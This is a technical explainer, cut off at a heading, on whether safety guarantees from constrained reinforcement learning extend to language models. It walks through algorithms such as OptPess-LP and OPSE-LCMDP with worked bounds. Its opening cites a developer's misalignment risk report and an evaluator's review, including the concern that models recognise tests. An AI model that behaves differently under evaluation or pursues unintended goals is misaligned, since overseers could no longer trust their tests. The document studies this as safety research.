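# Can provable safety guarantees from tabular learning theory reach large neural models?

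## What does a provable safety guarantee say?

A provable safety guarantee is a theorem that limits how badly a system can behave, provided that stated assumptions hold. For systems that learn from experience, most such theorems come from learning theory, which studies how much a learner can infer from a given amount of data. The strongest of them concern an agent that learns by trial and error while staying within a safety limit throughout. They also assume a world small enough that every situation in it could be listed as a row in a table. Large neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, do not operate in such small worlds, and it is far from obvious that any guarantee of this kind can be extended to them.

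The usual alternative to proof is expert judgement. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, many worded in terms such as "unlikely" and "low". Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as dangerous capabilities appearing suddenly with scale, or models recognising tests more often than anyone believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They found the report inadequate for ruling out misalignment. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a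 reason that weakens as models become more capable.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that companies do not make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Any competent reader could check the proof of a theorem, and its conclusion would hold for any model that meets the assumptions, however capable the model is. However, checking the proof would not show whether a real system meets those assumptions.

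### Agents, policies and costs

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by acting. At each step the agent is in some *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a number called the *reward* and moves to a new state. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade, uses the example of a maze, where the state is the agent's cell and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. An *episode* is one run of a fixed number of steps, H, after which the agent returns to the start. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns in an episode, averaged over chance events. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*.

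Nothing so far keeps the agent from breaking things in pursuit of reward. The usual remedy is to give each action a second number, its cost, and to cap the total. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. For episodes of H steps it reads:

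maximise over policies π: E[ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

subject to: E[ c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_H, a_H) ] ≤ τ

Here s and a are the states and actions that occur when the agent follows π, r is the reward, c is the cost, E is the average over random outcomes, and τ is the budget.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowded hall, with reward 10 and cost 2, or a long route down an empty corridor, with reward 6 and cost 0. The budget is an average cost of 1 per trip. The robot would exceed it by always taking the hall, and would leave it unused by always taking the corridor. The best policy tosses a fair coin before each trip, for an average reward of 8 at an average cost of exactly 1. Optimal policies in a CMDP often have to be random in this way.

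When the designer knows all the transition probabilities and the problem is small, finding the best policy is routine. The unknowns are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard methods solve efficiently. A learning agent has to discover the transition probabilities by acting, and it can exceed its cost limit in the process. Zero-violation algorithms prevent this, but they need help, such as a policy already known to be safe.

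### Tables and functions

The linear programme has one unknown for every pair of state and action. Most learning algorithms with strong guarantees likewise keep a separate estimate for each pair, and improve it whenever the agent tries that action in that state. This is called the *tabular setting*. A maze of 100 cells with four moves in each needs 400 estimates, few enough that an agent can try every move in every cell.

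Theorists know quite precisely how long that takes. They usually ask for a *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, guarantee, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner ends up with a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that with S states, A actions and horizon H, this requires on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better in general. In the 100-cell maze, with episodes of 20 steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, getting within 1 point of the best possible total takes about 3.2 million episodes, which a simulator could run.

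The problem with the formula is its dependence on S, the number of states. Go has far too many positions for any player to visit more than a tiny fraction of them, and a learner that treats each position separately knows nothing about those it hasn't visited. *Function approximation* addresses this by fitting a single function with adjustable parameters, such as a weighted sum of a few state features or a neural network, and using it to estimate values for states the learner has never seen. This lets the learner generalise, but the proof must then include an assumption that relates the unseen states to the seen ones.

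### Training error, true error and regret

Generalisation is easiest to analyse where the learner does not act at all. A classifier that labels photographs learns from a fixed set of n examples, and the standard assumption is that these are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.): each is a separate random draw from one unchanging source, which also supplies the photographs the classifier will meet in use. Its *training error* is the share of the n examples it gets wrong. Its *true error* is the share it would get wrong over the whole source, which nobody can observe directly. If the classifier comes from a collection of N possible ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ

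true error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The bound holds for all N classifiers at once, so it covers whichever one the training procedure picks. Chaudhry and Ren point out that this works because the learner can reuse its data, scoring every candidate on the same set of labelled photographs. An agent in a maze can't reuse its data this way, because its choices determine which cells it sees. For example, a run in which it always turned left is poor evidence about a policy of turning right.

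For learners that act, theorists therefore often count losses along the way. *Regret* is the total reward lost over the whole of learning, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one:

regret after K episodes = Σ [ value of the reference policy − value of the policy used in episode k ], summed over k = 1, …, K.

If regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes, K, a hundredfold increase in episodes raises regret only tenfold, and the average loss per episode falls to a tenth, which means the agent is learning. But a regret of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes could mean a loss of 0.1 in every episode, or a loss of 10 in each of the first hundred and none after that. Steier therefore calls regret an average-case measure, and observes that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges. Regret in reward also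 doesn't account for cost, so a safety theorem needs a separate statement about the budget.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Each of these theorems has four parts: the quantity it bounds, the scope over which the bound holds, the assumptions, and the bound's numerical value.

| Guarantee | Quantity bounded | Scope | Main assumptions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound for a classifier | True error | Average over inputs | i.i.d. examples | Training error plus a gap that shrinks with n |
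| PAC guarantee in a small maze | Reward lost by the final policy | Average over episodes | Few states, fixed transition odds | At most ε |
| Zero-violation learning | Expected cost | Every policy run during learning | Few states, a safe baseline policy | At most τ |
| Barrier function | Entry into a forbidden set of states | Every moment, from every permitted start | A correct model of the system's motion | No entries |

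The scope of these guarantees causes the most confusion, because the CMDP constraint limits only average cost. The delivery robot with its coin satisfies a budget of 1 even though it incurs a cost of 2 on half its trips. A policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one satisfies the same budget, but if cost stands for injuries, few people would call it safe. Even zero violation, in its usual sense, means only that every policy the agent tries has an acceptable average. Some dangers require a limit that holds at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. Control engineers tend to start from this stricter notion. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) defines a system as safe if it never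 enters the unsafe set, whichever permitted state it starts from. A barrier function is a function of the state that certifies this by showing that no path leads out of the safe region.

The guarantee's scope also includes the probability δ, which is the chance that the learner drew data so unrepresentative that the bound fails. A bound on average cost with δ = 0.01 therefore does not mean that 99% of episodes are harmless.

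A safety guarantee covers only the quantity the designer wrote down. Torque is easy to specify, but it is hard to write a cost function that equals 1 exactly when a chatbot's answer is misleading. If the designer uses a poor proxy for harm, the proof applies only to the proxy. The assumptions deserve the same scrutiny. Steier warns that guarantees for linear models require rewards and transitions to be linear in known features, and that applying them to features taken from an arbitrary deep network can lead to misplaced confidence. The theorem is still true in that case, but it no longer applies to the system.

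### When the number is useless

A bound can be correct and rest on reasonable assumptions but still give no information. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. For example, the error bound above can be applied to a classifier with a training error of 2% on 50,000 photographs, with δ = 0.05. If the classifier has 100 parameters stored at 16 bits each, it can take at most 2^1,600 different forms, so ln N is about 1,109, the gap is 10.5 percentage points, and the true error is at most 12.5%. With 10,000 parameters, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 107%, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. At a billion parameters, which is small for a current language model, the gap alone exceeds 33,000 percentage points.

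Bounds on cost can be vacuous in the same way. If each of 20 steps costs at most 1, no policy can cost more than 20, so a theorem that caps the total at 25 adds no information. A vacuous bound is not evidence of danger. The classifier with 10,000 parameters may well be wrong only 3% of the time, even though the calculation doesn't show it. Since 2017, many researchers have worked on finding non-vacuous bounds for deep networks.

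### A language model as a policy

A language model is easy to describe in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. An episode might be one reply, with a reward for how helpful a reader finds it and a cost if it contains, for example, working instructions for making a poison.

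With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text 1,000 positions long has 100,000^1000, or 10^5000, possible states. The visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no table can hold an entry for each state, and no training run could visit more than a tiny fraction of them. The tabular rate still holds mathematically, but it guarantees a loss of at most 1 point only after about 10^5014 episodes, so the guarantee has no practical use.

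The trajectory tree algorithm of Kearns, Mansour and Ng, as described by Chaudhry and Ren, drops the table and looks only for the best policy within a given collection. The agent acts at random and reweights the results to estimate how well every policy in the collection would have done. The bound no longer depends on the number of states, but it does depend on A^H, the number of possible action sequences, which for the language model is again 10^5000. Without further assumptions, no method can avoid this. Suppose a tree forks in two at every step and only one branch ends in a reward, with no hint along the way as to which. After 20 forks there are about a million branches, and a learner can only try them one after another. Real text is surely easier to learn from than this tree, since similar passages tend to have similar continuations and consequences. A usable guarantee for a language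 model has to state this regularity as a mathematical assumption, and someone then has to show that the assumption is true.

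## What do the guarantees for small, fully listed worlds prove?

An agent in the tabular setting can try everything, but some of those trials may be harmful, and it cannot know which until it has made them. Early results allowed the agent to exceed its safety limit while it learned, but bounded the total excess. Later results reduced the excess to zero, but made the agent extremely slow to try anything new.

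### Violations that grow like a square root

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) studies an agent that knows neither the transition probabilities nor the costs. Its algorithm, OptCMDP, keeps a *confidence set* of every CMDP still consistent with the agent's observations at a chosen confidence level. Before each episode, it picks the most favourable CMDP in the set, solves it with a linear programme and runs the resulting policy. An action the agent has seldom tried has a wide range of plausible costs, and OptCMDP assumes the lowest, so the agent treats unfamiliar actions as low-cost until experience shows otherwise.

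Efroni and colleagues proved that both the regret and the total violation of this algorithm grow like the square root of the number of episodes, K. The total violation is the amount by which each policy's expected cost exceeds the budget, summed over all episodes. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but the theorem sets no fixed limit on the total and allows violations in any episode.

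The strength of a guarantee also depends on whether savings on some trips can cancel excesses on others. Suppose the delivery robot, with its budget of 1, uses the crowded hall (cost 2) on odd-numbered trips and the empty corridor (cost 0) on even-numbered ones. After 100 trips, its total violation is zero if savings cancel excesses, and 50 if only the excesses count. Efroni and colleagues proved the stricter kind of bound for OptCMDP and a close variant. They also analysed two algorithms that need less computation, which penalise cost and increase the penalty whenever the agent exceeds its budget. They could bound only the sum with cancellation for these two, and they suspected that this limitation came from the method rather than from their proof. Many practical algorithms for safe reinforcement learning use the same kind of adjustable penalty.

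### How OptPess-LP reaches zero violation

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that the total violation can be exactly zero if the agent starts with a *safe baseline policy*, a policy π⁰ whose expected cost c⁰ is known to be strictly below the budget τ. The difference τ − c⁰ is the *safety margin*. For the delivery robot, the baseline could be to take the corridor every time, which gives a margin of 1. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) points out that some starting point of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that has to meet the constraint in every episode must have something safe to do in the first one.

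The algorithm of Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP, begins each episode by counting. For every state s, action a and step of the episode, it records the number of earlier visits, N. From those visits it computes the average reward, the average cost and the frequency of each next state. It then works out how far these averages could be from the truth, using a *confidence radius*:

β = √(Z / N), where Z = ln(16 S²AHK / δ).

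S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average in the table stays within β of its true value throughout learning. The logarithm comes from requiring so many estimates to be right at once.

Next, the algorithm shifts its estimates of reward and cost, both upwards:

optimistic reward = average reward + (1 + HS)(1 + 4H/(τ − c⁰)) β

pessimistic cost = average cost + (1 + HS) β

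Adding to the reward makes rarely tried actions attractive, while adding to the cost rules out any policy whose cost might be too high.

The algorithm first applies these figures to the baseline. If the baseline's pessimistic cost is at or above (τ + c⁰)/2, the midpoint between its true cost c⁰ and the budget τ, the agent runs the baseline again and collects more data. Once the pessimistic cost falls below that level, the algorithm solves a linear programme to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with a pessimistic cost of at most τ.

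Liu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most τ, and that the regret is at most of order

H³√(S³AK) / (τ − c⁰) + H⁵S³A / min{(τ − c⁰)², τ − c⁰},

ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof of zero violation bounds how far a policy's estimated cost can fall below its true cost. The agent may underestimate the cost of an action, by at most β. It may also misjudge where the action leads. There are S possible next states, the estimated probability of each is off by at most β, and the remaining cost from any of them is at most H, so this second error is at most HSβ. Together the two errors come to at most (1 + HS)β per step, which is exactly the amount the pessimistic cost adds. A policy's pessimistic cost is therefore never below its true cost, so any policy that passes the test is within the budget. While the agent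 is still running the baseline, the budget holds by assumption.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot's building has 10 locations, the robot has 4 possible moves at each, and a trip takes 10 steps. The robot will make K = 10⁹ trips, with δ = 0.05 and a margin of 1. Then Z = ln(1.28 × 10¹⁵), or about 34.8, and 1 + HS = 101. After one visit to a state-action pair, the surcharge on its cost is about 596, even though the true cost of a step is at most 1. After a million visits, the surcharge is still about 0.6 per step.

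The easiest case for the algorithm is a baseline that follows a single deterministic path. Every trip down the corridor then visits the same ten pairs, so N is simply the number of trips so far. If the average costs are also exactly right, the baseline's pessimistic cost is its true cost plus ten equal surcharges, and it passes the test when those surcharges add up to less than half the margin:

H(1 + HS)√(Z/N) < (τ − c⁰)/2

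N > 4H²(1 + HS)²Z / (τ − c⁰)² = 4 × 100 × 10,201 × 34.8 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸

The robot must go down the corridor about 140 million times before the algorithm lets it try anything else. At one trip a minute, that would take 270 years.

This formula includes the square of the number of states, so doubling that number to 20 roughly quadruples the wait, to about 580 million trips. Halving the margin has the same effect. With 27 states the wait exceeds a billion trips, so the robot would spend its entire working life in the corridor. A baseline that wanders around the building would take longer, because it would spread its visits over more pairs. Liu and colleagues' general bound on the length of this phase grows with the cube of the number of states.

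Exploration begins slowly even after the baseline has passed. An action that the robot has never tried still carries the surcharge of 596, and the budget has only about 0.5 to spare, so the linear programme can include that action only as a random choice on about one trip in 1,200.

The safety guarantee still holds, whether there are 10 states or 10 million, and from the first trip, because the robot keeps repeating what its designer already knew to be safe. But the guarantee that the robot will learn to do anything better becomes vacuous. Each step earns at most 1, so regret can never exceed HK, which is 10¹⁰ here. With the constants from the paper's proof, the leading term of the regret bound is about 1.5 × 10¹¹, or 15 times as much. This term alone would stay above HK until the robot had made about 250 billion trips. The robot might learn faster than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee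 it.

Dropping the baseline does not help. Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for an agent that knows only that some policy with cost c⁰ exists, not which one. The algorithm tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks over time, and they prove that the total violation then stays below a constant, however many episodes follow. Savings can again cancel excesses in this total. The constant depends on how long the tightening takes to shrink to half the margin, which is about 170 billion episodes in the robot's building, so the bound on total violation exceeds 10¹². For this algorithm, the safety bound is the vacuous one, because one trip can exceed the budget by at most 9, and a billion trips can therefore produce a violation of at most 9 × 10⁹.

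Researchers are still improving this kind of result. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) proves a nearly constant bound on total violation, even when safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. But its regret bound grows like K^(5/6) rather than K^(1/2), where K is the number of episodes. Over a billion episodes, that makes the bound about a thousand times larger, ignoring constants. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can violate constraints only during an initial estimation phase, when any policy may be unsafe.

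### Have the constants improved?

Liu and colleagues reported no experiments with their algorithms. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found its performance "singularly bad", because it kept choosing the baseline for very long stretches. Unlike OptPess-LP, their own algorithm, DOPE, is optimistic about transitions as well as rewards, so it plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data allow. Its confidence radius also differs, because it depends on how variable the outcomes have been. If a move has always led to the same place, the uncertainty about where it leads shrinks like 1/N rather than 1/√N.

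This makes a large difference in the corridor, where every move has the same result each time. With the constants in their paper, Bura and colleagues' condition for the baseline to pass holds after a little over 200,000 trips, about 600 times fewer than OptPess-LP needs. However, DOPE does not take full advantage of this, because it fixes the length of the baseline phase beforehand from a general bound of order S²AH⁴/(τ − c⁰)². For the robot's building, that is 4 million trips, ignoring constants and logarithms.

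In experiments, DOPE had no violations and moved away from its baseline much sooner than OptPess-LP did, while OptCMDP clearly exceeded the budget. But the test problems were tiny. One had three states arranged in a ring, and another was a media player whose state was the number of packets in its buffer, from 0 to 20. A later refinement, DOPE+, reduces the regret bound's dependence on episode length from H³ to H^2.5. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced DOPE+, reports that it had lower regret than DOPE and no violations in a test with three states and 200,000 episodes.

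A different idea removes the long baseline phase altogether. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm that tosses a weighted coin before each episode. Depending on the result, the agent runs either the baseline or a new policy that it has not yet shown to be safe. If w is the highest expected cost that the new policy could plausibly have, the probability of running the baseline is

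λ = (w − τ) / (w − c⁰),

or zero if w is already within the budget. On the robot's first trip nothing is known about the new policy, so w is 10, the most that ten steps can cost. With a budget of 1 and a baseline that costs nothing, λ is 9/10. The robot can therefore try something new on one trip in ten, starting on the first day. Its expected cost is at most 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is exactly the budget.

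Zuo and Stradi also improve how regret depends on the margin. Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses this method to look for a policy with a larger margin than the original baseline, then uses that policy as the baseline. If d is the initial margin and ρ is the largest margin of any policy, the regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), ignoring the numbers of states, actions and steps. A small initial margin therefore adds a fixed amount to the regret but does not multiply the √K term. They also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors.

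For the version with a fixed baseline, Zuo and Stradi give a bound that still depends on the number of states, counting each location once for every step of the trip. Even in the robot's building, which has only 10 locations, the bound comes to about 7 × 10⁸ before constants and logarithms, compared with the trivial limit of 10¹⁰. It is therefore informative only if the omitted factors multiply to less than about 15. This is still a great improvement on the bound for OptPess-LP.

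### What an expected cost allows

Zero violation limits only the average, so a single trip can still go far over budget. With the weighted coin, the robot may follow a policy it has no information about on one in ten early trips, and such a trip could use 10 times the budget.

The alternative is a *step-wise constraint*, which limits the cost of each step separately, so that a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) defines a state as unsafe if its cost is above a threshold, and requires the agent to avoid unsafe states entirely. The agent must therefore also avoid *potentially unsafe* states, from which no action is certain to keep it safe. For example, a car heading for a wall may be in a state with no cost even though every available action could lead to a crash. The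 method finds potentially unsafe states by working backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, it marks every state from which no action is certain to avoid the states already marked for the following step.

Xiong and colleagues' agent is given no baseline or known safe actions, so it can't avoid violations entirely, because it has to discover the unsafe states by entering some of them. It starts by treating every state as safe and updates its estimates as evidence arrives. They prove that the total violation, counted without cancellation, grows at most in proportion to the square root of the product of S and the total number of steps, plus a fixed term, and that no algorithm can improve on this growth in general. If every unsafe state is above the threshold by a clear gap, the total eventually stops growing.

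*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to costs that depend on the action as well as the state. It assumes only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. The leading term of its violation bound is H√(SAK), which for the robot's billion trips is about 2 million, before constants and logarithms. If each unsafe step exceeds the threshold by 0.5, that corresponds to about 4 million unsafe steps out of 10 billion. This is a small share, but unacceptable if each one were an injury. Zuo and colleagues also found that safety constraints can make learning easier. When the constraints rule out the actions with the most unpredictable results, the rewards of the remaining policies vary less, and the agent needs less data to compare them.

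### Safe at every step, from the start

Some algorithms keep an agent safe at every step while it learns, but they need more information in advance. They maintain a set of states that they can certify as safe, and expand it from the edges. A recent example is CoLSafe-MDP, from *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026). The paper's motivating example is a Mars rover that explores unfamiliar ground with little computing power. The rover has a map divided into squares and is told in advance which square each move leads to. It is not told how safe each square is, except for a few where it starts.

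The rover can go further if we assume that the terrain's safety level is *Lipschitz continuous* with a known constant L, meaning it changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Suppose the required safety level is 0.5, L is 0.2 per metre, and the rover's measurements show that a square has a level of at least 0.9. Then every square within two metres must be safe too, even if the rover has never been there.

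Before adding a square to its safe set, the algorithm also checks that the rover can reach it from the current set and return through certified squares. OptPess-LP doesn't need this check because each episode returns the agent to the start, but a real rover that drives into a crater may stay there. The rover then travels to the square at the edge of the safe set where its uncertainty is greatest, takes a measurement and repeats the process. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe square.

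Earlier methods of this kind estimated safety with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSafe-MDP instead takes a weighted average of nearby measurements. It stores running totals for each square, so processing a new measurement takes the same small amount of computation no matter how many came before. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe squares as a Gaussian-process method, in much less time and with no safety violations.

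Averaging in measurements from neighbouring squares blurs the estimate by an amount that more data cannot remove, so squares that are only just safe may stay off limits permanently. The assumption about L is a more serious concern. If the designer sets L too low, the rover may certify a square on the far side of a cliff edge, and the proof no longer guarantees its safety. The safe set hardly grows if L is too high. Murali and colleagues suggest that L can be estimated from data, but an estimate from gentle ground need not hold near a cliff.

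## Do the guarantees survive linear function approximation?

The Mars rover could certify squares it had never visited because its designer assumed that safety changes gradually with distance. Linear function approximation makes the stronger assumption that a short list of features determines how every action turns out. If this is true, an agent can learn about states it will never see, and the theorems no longer depend on the number of states.

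In a *linear CMDP*, each pair of state s and action a has a vector of d known numbers, its features φ(s, a). Transitions, rewards and costs are all exactly linear in these features:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′)

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

c(s, a) = φ(s, a) · γ

The agent knows φ but not μ, θ or γ. In the simplest case, the features are nonnegative and sum to 1. Each component of μ is then a fixed probability distribution over next states, and each feature is the probability of drawing the next state from the corresponding distribution. A tabular CMDP is also linear, with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA.

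In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied the version without costs. They showed that the value of every policy is then also linear in φ, so the agent needs only d weights for each step of the episode, however many states there are. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, was the first for this setting to need only polynomial data and computation without a simulator or further assumptions.

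### From counting visits to measuring vectors

In a table, the uncertainty about a pair shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. With features, most pairs have no visits at all, so the agent needs another measure. It keeps a d × d matrix,

Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the feature vectors of all past observations. The uncertainty about a pair is then proportional to

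w = √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

which is the length of the pair's feature vector measured against past data. Jin and colleagues interpret 1/w² as the effective number of samples in the direction of φ. In a table, w is exactly 1/√(N + 1).

Suppose there are two features and the agent has made 99 observations, all with φ = (1, 0). Another pair with those features has w = 0.1, while a pair with φ = (0, 1) has w = 1, as if the agent had no data. A pair with φ = (0.8, 0.6) has w of about 0.61. If the agent then makes 99 observations with φ = (0, 1), w falls to 0.1 for all three pairs, even though the agent has never tried the pair with φ = (0.8, 0.6).

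A proof also has to show that these lengths shrink quickly enough, and it does so with the *elliptical potential* argument. An observation with length w multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + w². If every φ has ordinary length at most 1, the determinant can't exceed (1 + K)^d after K observations. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that w² ≤ 2 ln(1 + w²) when w is at most 1, gives

Σ w² ≤ 2d ln(1 + K), and therefore Σ w ≤ √(2dK ln(1 + K)).

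*Provably Efficient UCB-type Algorithms For Learning Predictive State Representations* (2023) gives a general form of this derivation, and *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) notes that the rate of growth is the best possible. With 10 features and a million observations, the lengths add up to at most about 16,600, or 0.017 on average. At most about 27,600 of them can exceed 0.1, and neither bound depends on the number of states.

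The proof multiplies w by a factor of order dH to get a confidence radius. The d in this factor arises because the agent estimates the value of the next state with a function fitted to the same data, so the bound must hold for every value function the algorithm could produce. This is the same problem as choosing among N classifiers, where the bound contained √(ln N). Here about d² numbers describe a value function, so ln N is of order d², and its square root is of order d.

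### How OPSE-LCMDP stays within the budget

Safety adds a computational problem, because the linear programmes behind OptPess-LP and its successors are too large to solve when there are too many states to list. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* with OPSE-LCMDP, the first algorithm for linear CMDPs to combine zero violation in every episode with regret that grows like √K. It needs a safe baseline policy with a known safety margin ξ. The paper treats rewards and costs as known, so the agent has to learn only the transitions.

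Before each episode, the algorithm computes optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, using w as the measure of uncertainty. It combines them in a *softmax policy*, which gives every action some chance but strongly favours those with high scores:

probability of a ∝ exp( [optimistic reward + bonus − λ × pessimistic cost] / κ )

Reward and cost here are the totals expected over the rest of the episode. The bonus is a reward for uncertainty, κ controls how random the policy is, and λ is the weight on safety. With λ = 0 the agent explores without regard to cost, and with a large λ it mostly avoids cost.

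The algorithm first tests the most cautious policy, with λ at a preset maximum. If even this policy's pessimistic cost is over the budget, the agent runs the baseline. Otherwise the algorithm tests the policy with λ = 0, and the agent runs it if it passes. If that policy fails, the algorithm searches for the right weight between 0 and the maximum by *bisection*, repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half of the range whose lower end fails and upper end passes. The agent then runs the policy at the upper end of the final range.

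As with OptPess-LP, zero violation follows because, with high probability, no tested policy's pessimistic cost is below its true cost. The guarantee holds even if the bisection misses the best value of λ.

The rest of the proof relies on the softmax because it makes the policy change smoothly as the agent's estimates change. If the agent always took the best action, a tiny change in its estimates could switch that action and change the policy abruptly. The softmax policy's change can still be steep, since Kitamura and colleagues can only show that a shift in λ changes the estimated cost by at most about (KH)^H times as much. For 10-step episodes and K = 10¹¹, that factor is 10¹²⁰. But each halving doubles the precision, so about 400 halvings are enough.

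The elliptical potential argument limits how often the agent falls back on the baseline. Kitamura and colleagues prove that this happens only when the lengths w along the baseline's path add up to more than about ξ/(4dH). Since there can't be many long vectors, the number of such episodes is at most of order d³H⁴/ξ², ignoring a factor that grows like ln K. The total regret is at most of order

H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ² + (H⁴/ξ)√(d⁵K),

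again ignoring logarithms. The first term is the regret of LSVI-UCB, which has no safety constraint. The second is the cost of running the baseline. The third arises because the pessimistic test can exclude the best policy, and the algorithm needs the bonus to make up for this.

### What the bound is worth

Regret can never exceed HK, so the third term is informative only when

K > d⁵H⁶/ξ².

For 10 features, 10 steps and a margin of 1, this is 10¹¹ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At one trip a minute, the delivery robot would need about 190,000 years. The limit on baseline trips is of order 10⁷, which would take about 19 years. Without the safety constraint, the same calculation gives d³H² = 10⁵ episodes, so in this example the constraint makes the requirement a million times larger.

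Linear function approximation also gives no advantage in a small environment. Representing the robot's building, with 10 locations and 4 moves, as a table takes 40 features, which raises the threshold for OPSE-LCMDP to 10¹⁴ trips. By the same calculation, DOPE+, the tabular algorithm from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, needs about 400,000 trips. If 10 features were enough for a building of any size, the linear bound would become better than the tabular one at about 5,000 locations.

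Kitamura and colleagues compare their result with two others for linear problems. The algorithm of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024) allows total violations to grow like √K, and its computing time grows like K^H. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) limits the cost of every step, but its agent must know a safe action in every state. The last column below uses 10 features, 10 steps and a margin of 1 per episode, or 0.1 per step for the step-wise limit.

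| Algorithm | What stays within the limit | Computing time | Leading term of regret | Episodes until informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE+ (tabular) | Expected cost of every policy run | Grows with the number of states | √(S²AH⁵K) / ξ | 4 × 10⁵ (10 states, 4 actions) |
| Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff | No single episode; total violation grows like √K | Exponential in H | √(d³H⁴K) | 10⁵ |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues | Cost of every step | Polynomial | √(d³H⁴K) / ξ | 10⁷ |
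| OPSE-LCMDP | Expected cost of every policy run | Polynomial | √(d⁵H⁸K) / ξ | 10¹¹ |

Kitamura and colleagues caution that bounds for different safety requirements are not directly comparable. A limit on every step can be too strict. They give the example of a drone, which can safely use a lot of power for a moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery. In their experiments on several small linear problems, OPSE-LCMDP never violated the constraint, while the algorithm of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff did. But OPSE-LCMDP handles only one constraint, and every episode must begin in the same state, so the proof does not cover an adversary who chooses the starting state.

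The step-wise result depends on the shape of the set of available actions. Roknilamouki and colleagues describe a car that must either wait at a junction or accelerate hard to merge ahead of traffic, with nothing safe in between. Their agent begins with small random variations on the known safe action, which are certain to be safe because a small change in features can change a linear cost only slightly. It considers actions as different as accelerating only after this phase.

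This phase repairs a step that fails in the usual proof. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, published a regret bound for step-wise safety that borrowed its count of possible value functions from the unconstrained case. Roknilamouki and colleagues found that this was a mistake. A safe agent maximises over the actions it currently believes to be safe, so a tiny change in the estimated cost can remove an action from the set and change the value function drastically, which the borrowed count doesn't allow for. Unconstrained theory has had errors too. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), which reaches the best possible regret up to logarithmic factors, acknowledges that other researchers found a flaw in its first version, since corrected.

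### How strong is the linear assumption?

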